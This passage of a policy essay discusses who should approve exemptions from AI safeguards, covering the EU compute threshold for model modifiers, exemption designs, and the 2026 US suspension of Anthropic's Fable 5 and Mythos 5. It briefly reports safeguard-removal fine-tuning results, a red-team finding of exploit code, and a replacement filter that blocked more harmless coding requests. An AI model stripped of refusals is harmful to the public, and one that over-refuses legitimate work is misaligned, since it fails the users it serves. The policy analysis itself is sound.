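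In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained that a modifier becomes responsible when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test compares computing:

C_mod > C_orig ÷ 3

C_mod is the computing used for the modification, and C_orig is the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find or estimate C_orig, the Commission substitutes 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Someone who passes the test with an ordinary model has to document only their own changes and new data. If the model has systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce that risk.

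Very few users will come close. A common estimate of training computing is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose the virologist's hospital takes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own. The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so only the tokens matter:

100 million ÷ 15 trillion = 1/150,000

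The hospital would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold, so it can start immediately, keep its data on its own machines, and does not have to follow the rules for model developers. If it builds the result into a diagnostic product, medical device law may still apply, as may the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems once they take effect.

The same test misses dangerous modifications because computing is a very poor guide to whether someone has removed a safeguard, though it is a reasonable guide to whether they have built what amounts to a new model. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, 305 million tokens of hazardous biology were enough for a serious attack on models trained on 550 billion tokens, and removing refusals can take even less. An attacker could use about 600 times as much as the experiments did before reaching the Commission's threshold.

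The Commission presents the figure as indicative, so it could look at other signs of a significant change. A test based on the result of the modification would be closer to the FDA's distinction between servicing a scanner and remanufacturing it. Under such a test, someone might become responsible by publishing a model that had lost most of its refusals on weapons or gained a specified level of skill in virology. The modifier would then need to test the model, which is easy for simple refusals but difficult and expensive for expertise.

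Even a better threshold would mainly influence those who expect to face a fine, such as hospitals and companies. Someone planning a mass killing would ignore it. Assigning responsibility also doesn't give users any new access. It helps the virologist only if a modifiable model is already available, and it lets the security researcher work on a downloaded model but doesn't oblige any company to lift its filters.

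### Comparing the five forms

The table compares how each form would work for someone who wants to use it. The entries for supervised facilities describe the design above, since existing services provide only part of it.

| | Vetted access | Safe harbour | State licence | Supervised facility | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Two days to many weeks | None once a company adopts it | Months or more | Admission, then a queue | None |
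| Cost to small users | Low for basic access, high for advanced | Low | High | Depends on public funding | None below the threshold |
| Main leak | Dishonest customers | Attackers posing as researchers | Insiders and stolen copies | Smuggled files or knowledge | Anyone the law doesn't deter |
| Privacy | Developer may keep prompts | Same as for other customers | Background checks and inspections | User's data enters the facility | Data can stay with the user |
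| Tools and outside help | Varies by company | Covers testers, rarely their suppliers | Licensed people only | Facility can supply both | Anyone can offer them |
| Duration | No fixed end | Until the company changes its policy | One to three years in the US examples | One project | As long as the law lasts |
| Revocation | By the developer | By the company, for future work | By an agency, under set rules | By the operator | No permission to revoke |
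| Appeal | Mostly a new application | Only if the company provides one | Formal appeal or hearing | Depends on the operator | Courts |

The row on tools matters most to people who can't do the technical work themselves. Anthropic lets an approved firm use its models on a client's systems if the firm gets separate approval for that service, and the client receives only finished work. A small hospital without a security team could therefore get help from such a firm. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules forbid extending access to customers. Users of US copyright exemptions can't get this kind of help where the ban on supplying tools and services applies.

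Forms of exemption that cause less delay often leak more, so the right form depends on how much harm a leak could do. The invented figures from the earlier virology lock example illustrate this. Suppose vetted access serves 600 of the 1,000 laboratories and loses 10% of the lock's protection to leaks, as the exemption did in that example, while a facility serves 400, loses 1% and costs $5 million a year. The table gives the net benefit of each in millions of dollars a year, compared with no lock.

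| Choice | An attack causes $10 billion of harm | An attack causes $100 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lock for everyone | +10 | +370 |
| Lock with vetted access | **+22** | +346 |
| Lock with a supervised facility | +17 | **+373** |

Vetted access is better when the danger is smaller because it reaches more laboratories. When the danger is larger, each percentage point of leakage costs $4 million, so the facility is better. But it is only slightly better than a lock with no exemptions, and it would be worse if it leaked 2% instead of 1%.

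The forms can also be combined. A developer could accept a hospital's pathogen registration as evidence in its vetting, so that the hospital didn't have to prove the same things twice. A developer could also give approved users answers through its ordinary service and send only those who need to retrain the model to a facility. Safe harbours could protect people who test whether either arrangement lets unapproved users gain access.

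For now, the security researcher can use basic vetted access for most questions and an open-weight model for the rest. The virologist can get answers from a restricted model through the hospital, or fine-tune an unrestricted one on the hospital's machines. Under their published access rules, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers a way to do both with the same model.

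## Who should decide which users may lift a safeguard

Most forms of exemption need someone to approve or refuse users. The developer has usually done this for the leading hosted models, but in June 2026 the US government took control of access to two of them for 18 days. Any such system requires decisions about which capabilities to lock, who qualifies for an exemption, who hears appeals and who is accountable for mistakes. These decisions call for different skills, and the same body need not make them all.

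### Four separate decisions

Before a hospital virologist can apply for access, somebody has to decide which capabilities to lock. For advanced virology, that means judging whether it is dangerous enough to withhold and whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The answer is the same for every hospital, so a body could spend months consulting scientists and intelligence agencies, then review the answer as models change.

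Deciding who qualifies means checking facts about each applicant, such as whether a virologist works at a particular hospital and whether that hospital secures its computers. There could be thousands of applicants, and during an outbreak they would need answers within days.

*Who hears appeals.* The reviewer has to be independent of whoever refused the application, and has to see the evidence behind the refusal.

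A decision-maker who is blamed only for bad approvals will refuse too often, much as TP-Link blocked more router firmware than it needed to. Approving an attacker could lead to deaths and would probably become public, but few people notice when a good researcher is refused and a project never starts. Publishing the number of refusals and how long decisions take would expose some of the harm from refusing.

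There is no agreed measure of danger for the first decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) outlines a scale for rating jailbreaks, which the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a technique on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first two criteria would work equally well for rating a locked capability. A limit on training computation would be simpler, but like the EU's threshold, it would miss many dangerous modifications. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends also testing for dangerous capabilities, checking for significant changes after training, and considering whether the weights are open.

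### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on June 9, 2026. On June 12, it received an order barring foreign nationals from using them, and switched both off for everyone. The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for particular transactions. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

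Commerce's authority was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long advised companies that using software over the internet isn't an export. A bill to let the department regulate remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, almost any attacker could have used another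 model, and the withdrawal prevented very little harm. But Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the fear that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

The table shows who made each of the four decisions.

| Decision | What happened in June 2026 |
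|---|---|
| Capabilities to lock | Commerce restricted both models entirely, not just their hacking abilities |
| Who qualified | On June 26, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5 |
| Appeals | Anthropic negotiated with officials, and one customer sued |
| Mistakes | Customers bore their own losses |

Device manufacturers used the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge the repair exemption in court, but Anthropic and its customers had much less chance of using it to challenge export controls that cut off access to an AI model. Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, exempts most export-control functions from the Act's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. A challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are usually harder to win.

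Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, is a California company whose software developers include Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Legion asked the court to cancel the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, on June 30, much sooner than an ordinary lawsuit could have reached a judgment. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

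Negotiation ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. The new filter also blocked more of users' harmless coding requests, and users had no say in the settlement.

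### A licensing system without published rules

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, after telling officials who the partners were. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the Anthropic order made such requests difficult to refuse. Yet the June 2 executive order that set up the government's voluntary framework expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

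The administration reportedly finished that framework in August but didn't publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, pointed out in Lawfare in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). If applicants aren't allowed to read a standard, they can't show that they meet it.

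The government acted three days after the models' release. If the danger had been real and unique to Fable 5, holding a public hearing first might have given attackers weeks to exploit it. But an emergency justifies only postponing the hearing. Commerce could have restricted the models immediately, then given Anthropic written reasons within days and an independent review soon afterwards.

### How the candidates compare

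The table gives a rough assessment of the bodies that could make some or all of the four decisions.

| | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Speed | Secret evidence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its own model best | Sells access and competes with some applicants | Hours to weeks | Has usage logs but little intelligence | Mainly to customers and investors |
| Copyright Office and Librarian | Copyright | Sells nothing, but faces industry lobbying | Up to several years | Relies on a public record | Published reasons and court review |
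| Medical or infrastructure regulator | Knows the field and its users | May be close to the industry | Weeks to years | Some | Legal duties and court review |
| Government AI testing body | Knows how to test models | Political pressure and reliance on developers | Days to months | Often available | Varies by country |
| University or professional board | Knows the applicant and the research | May benefit from approving its own members | Weeks | Rarely available | Reputation and funding rules |
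| Court | Law, with help from experts | Usually little | Months to years | Available under special procedures | Published reasons and appeals |
| Legislature | General | Lobbying and party politics | Often years | Available to some members | Elections |

Medical and infrastructure regulators know what hospitals and power companies need, and the FDA's part in the repair disputes shows how useful that knowledge can be. But these regulators don't specialise in testing language models, so they would need help to decide whether a withheld virology module would give attackers anything they don't already have.

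The testing bodies have that skill, but their powers differ. CAISI's testing before release is voluntary, and the UK's AI Security Institute also depends on cooperation. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic didn't submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute before the model's September launch, although it gave similar US organisations access. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, ask its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer for refusing. The developer can challenge its decisions in court. None of these bodies was designed to judge thousands of individual users.

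University boards are better suited to that job. American institutions that receive federal money for genetic engineering research already need biosafety committees, which must include at least two outsiders. Such a committee could confirm the virologist's project and precautions. It might be too generous to its own institution, so another body should check some of its approvals. The unaffiliated security researcher would need to go through a professional association or similar body that accepts people without an employer.

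### The Copyright Office and H.R. 6028

The Copyright Office has the most experience of running public exemptions from digital locks, but it is poorly suited to decide who should have access to dangerous biology. In the 2024 round, the Register suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to handle AI research. Perlmutter (2026), in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Office had about 450 full-time employees, significantly fewer than in 1976. They also register copyrights, support a small-claims tribunal and oversee parts of music licensing.

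Congress is considering changing who controls the Office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, known as H.R. 6028, would make these changes:

| | Current law | H.R. 6028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants section 1201 exemptions | Librarian of Congress, on the Register's recommendation | Register |
| Who appoints the Register | Librarian | President, with Senate approval |
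| Register's term | No fixed term | Ten years, with further terms of five |
| Who appoints the Librarian | President, with Senate approval | A majority of four congressional leaders |
| NTIA's part in exemptions | Register consults it, and must report and comment on its views | Register consults it |

Senior members of four congressional committees would recommend three candidates for Register, and the President "may consider" them. The Register would have to be a US citizen with experience in copyright law.

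The last row could matter to AI researchers because the bill would keep the Register's consultation with NTIA but remove the specific duty to report and comment on NTIA's views. In 2024 NTIA supported an exemption for them, and the Register had to explain why she disagreed.

EFF opposes the bill. It expects presidents to choose Registers who share their policy views, and copyright industries to spend more to influence the choice. It also objects to concentrating power over section 1201 in one official and to removing the Library's supervision, since the Library's mission is to give people access to knowledge. In March, EFF and other groups urged Congress not to rush the bill, but the House passed it without hearings.

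*House Passes Legislative Branch Improvements Legislation* (Committee on House Administration Democrats, 2026) reports that Joe Morelle, the committee's senior Democrat, presented the bill as an update to the appointment process and stressed that the amended version keeps the Copyright Office in the legislative branch. Supporters could add that the Librarian already follows most of the Register's recommendations, so the bill would formally give the Register a power the Register already largely exercises. Senate confirmation would also let elected politicians question candidates in public.

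Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026) describes the change differently, as a step towards letting the president appoint and fire the Register. The House passed the bill by voice vote on June 8. LegiScan's *US HB6028* (2026) shows that the Senate received it the next day and had taken no further action as of early September.

The bill would make little difference to most people who fine-tune models, because section 1201 probably doesn't stop them. But if developers began selling encrypted capability modules, an official chosen by the President could end up deciding which laboratories may decrypt them.

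### The case for developers

A developer knows its model before anyone else does, can see how customers use it and can adjust access one customer at a time. Anthropic built its new Fable 5 filter in about two weeks. An applicant whom one company refuses can also try another, which is a rough substitute for an appeal.

Developers who decide which users may lift a safeguard have to judge people who may also be their competitors. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's help with AI development, for example, could have reduced risk, held back rivals or both. Competition among developers also lets an attacker apply to one company after another until one approves the request by mistake. Developer control works only while the developer runs the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers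 publish the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

### The case for a public body

A public agency doesn't sell models. It can read classified reports about who is trying to build a weapon, and it can apply the same rules to every company, which leaves attackers with fewer alternatives. It can also explain its decisions and answer to elected politicians, though the June order shows that it won't necessarily do so.

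The main danger is political abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for a later administration. For example, the left-leaning Center for American Progress says that under secret rules, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

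A related dispute suggests that this fear is reasonable. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. A month later, in a separate case, a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case concerned safeguards on a model, but they show that courts can take months to review a security claim and still disagree.

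The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing, in which companies give CAISI new models a few weeks before release. This approach requires no new law and gives officials less power, but it doesn't help users whose requests a company has refused.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Congress could model the details on US speech law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to enforce a ban and carried the burden of proof. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing them should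 include First Amendment protections anyway. Congress would have to write such a law carefully, since Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### The case for dividing authority

No candidate is good at all four decisions, so a legislature could divide them:

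1. An agency decides which capabilities to lock, using published criteria and advice from AI testers and regulators in the field.
2. The developer decides on individual applications, relying on checks by hospitals, universities or professional bodies where it can.
3. An independent tribunal hears appeals within a fixed time. Its members have security clearance.
4. Users answer for misuse, developers for careless vetting, and the agency for the scope of the lock, through public reports and court review.

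In the virologist's case, the agency would already have listed viral mutation analysis as a locked capability and exempted diagnostic laboratories. The hospital's biosafety committee would confirm the project, and the developer would check the hospital's security. If the developer refused access, the tribunal could order it to reconsider or grant access. A developer with a commercial reason to exclude someone would no longer make the final decision, and officials wouldn't need to read every application.

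Secret evidence complicates appeals, but courts have dealt with it before. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had been ordered to give up wind-farm projects near a US Navy site. The appeals court in Washington held that the company should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and respond. Ralls had a property right to defend, which a rejected applicant for an AI service may not have, but a statute could give applicants the same protection. Tribunal members with security clearances could examine the classified evidence themselves.

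Dividing authority creates more points at which an application can be delayed. The hospital might satisfy its committee and then wait months for the agency to define the exemption. After an attack, the agency could blame the developer's checks, the developer could blame the hospital, and the hospital could say it had followed the agency's rules. Fixed deadlines and a written list of each body's duties would reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

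The extra steps are therefore worthwhile only for a few capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. For basic security work, a quick decision by the developer, with the option of an outside appeal, would probably be enough.

### Users outside the deciding country

The US order affected people who had no part in American politics. The Next Web reports that the order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while the institute was evaluating the models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. On June 26, the US government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, but only to a set of US organisations.

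Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands responded that access to leading models was now "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Foreign users have little formal influence over whether the US cuts off their access. They can't vote in US elections, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. As an American company, Legion LegalTech had an easier route into court than a hospital in Lyon would have had.

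A government may have good reasons to treat foreign applicants differently, since it can't easily inspect their laboratories or prosecute them. But nationality is a crude test. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and an allied government's safety testers, but not American criminals.

Excluding foreign users can also weaken the safeguard. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, writes that the episode made customers, especially in Europe, realise that they need a fallback, and that the most capable open models are Chinese. Axios explains in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the White House framework doesn't cover open models. A hospital that switches to an open model gives up a service that can detect misuse for a copy that no developer monitors.

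Allied governments could recognise each other's checks. For example, a French regulator could vet French hospitals, and the United States could accept the result unless it had specific contrary evidence. Kahn describes a broader proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman, in which at least Western governments would cooperate on common standards and get shared access to the technology in return. To protect foreign users, such an agreement would need to guarantee them notice before they lose access, except in an emergency, and a right to appeal. Without those terms, a hospital abroad would be wise to run essential diagnostic work on a downloaded model and use the restricted service only for work that could survive a sudden shutdown.
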